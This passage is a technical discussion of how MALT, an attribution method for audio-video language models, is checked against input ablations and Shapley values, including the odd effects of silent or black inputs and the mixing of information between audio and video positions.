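To check MALT against a different method, Cascone and colleagues kept each caption fixed, replaced one input, and measured how the scores of the same words changed. Because the caption is fixed, a tester can see how the replacement affected the support for a particular word, whereas ordinary input ablation lets the model write a new caption.

For source words in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B's captions, silencing the audio lowered the audio contribution by 0.66 points but raised the video contribution by 0.69. The other changes were smaller and nearly cancelled out, so the total score rose by only 0.06. A tester who saw only the total would conclude that the model had not used the sound. For sound words, video made up for less of the loss. The audio contribution fell by 1.19, the video contribution rose by 0.55, and the total fell by 0.69.

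Audio also partly compensated for missing video. With black frames, the video contribution to source words fell by 7.02 points, the audio contribution rose by 3.17 and the total fell by 3.30. In every model, the contribution of the earlier text rose whichever input was missing. The fixed caption still contained words based on the original clip, so the model could use "baby" in its own earlier text to support "crying".

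One way to handle compensation is to remove the inputs in both orders and average the results. Suppose a word's score is 10 with both inputs, 9 with only the picture, 8 with only the sound and 2 with neither. Removing the sound costs 1 point while the picture is present but 6 points once it is gone. The average effect of the sound is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(10-9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(8-2) = 3.5$$

By this measure, known as a Shapley value, MALT's audio contributions for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B had the right sign 95% of the time, up from 48% when only the sound was removed. But the correlation in size fell from 0.82 to 0.48.

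A simpler check is whether the input with the larger contribution is also the one whose removal does more damage. For Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, this was true of 91% of words, though always choosing video would be right for 85%. Among the words that depended more on sound, MALT identified just over half (54%), while scores based on attention weights identified at most 11%.

#### When silence raises the score

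The check failed for MiniCPM-o. In version 4.5, replacing the audio with silence reduced the audio contribution to sound words by 2.01 points, yet the total score of those words rose by 2.98. Using both silence and black frames raised the median score of all matched words from 106.75 to 129.38. Removing the evidence for a word shouldn't raise its score, so the blank inputs must have had effects of their own.

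Cascone and colleagues repeated the test with quiet white noise instead of silence. The score of sound words still rose, by 3.54 points. The score of source words rose by 1.20 with silence but fell by 2.15 with noise. The 1.20 rise could be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero, but the choice of replacement clearly matters, and neither silence nor noise simply removes the sound.

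These are raw scores, and a word becomes more likely only if its score rises relative to those of other candidate words. MiniCPM-o 4.5 may raise the scores of many words at once when an input is blank. Reporting the change in each word's probability would show whether silence makes the caption's words more likely or only raises scores generally.

The odd behaviour of the blank inputs also makes it hard to tell how well MALT works on this model. MALT identified only 1% of the words for which removing the sound had the larger effect. Either the attributions are wrong or the ablation is a poor standard to judge them by, and the data don't show which.

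### Where the model reads and where the information began

MALT credits the position the model reads from, which may not be where the information originated. If the caption is "a baby is crying", the model may take "baby" from the soundtrack and then base "crying" partly on "baby". MALT would credit that part of "crying" to the earlier text, although the information came from the soundtrack. The base-model comparison has the same problem, but MALT at least reports how much the text contributed.

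Picture and sound positions can also carry information from each other, and Jung and colleagues found that this shared information gathers in certain attention sinks. If such a sink is at a picture position, MALT counts everything the model reads from it as video, even if some of it came from the sound. A contribution from audio positions also doesn't prove that the model used the soundtrack, since those positions may hold information about what is visible.

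The swapped clips suggest that this mixing was limited in Qwen2.5-Omni. If its audio positions had carried much information about the picture, they should have contributed more than 0.19 points to words for the seen event. Mixing is harder to rule out in MiniCPM-o 4.5, where video positions contributed 10.40 points to heard words. Those points could come from information about the sound that had moved to the video positions, or from general support that the picture gives to many words. Subtracting the contributions to a competing word would help separate these possibilities.

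Another attribution method, *OmniTrace* by Yan, Guo and colleagues, also traces generated tokens to text, image, audio and video, but combines the results into explanations for longer spans. This may suit captions better, because a claim such as "a siren wails in the distance" is easier to check than each of its tokens.

Cascone and colleagues' results all come from a prompt to describe the scene and sounds together. A caption of both should draw heavily on the picture, so video's higher averages are not in themselves a fault. Applying MALT to Qwen2.5-Omni's answer about the helicopter clip would test visual bias more directly. If "helicopter" drew mainly on video positions when the instruction was to describe only the sound, this would show the bias that the base-model comparison only suggests.
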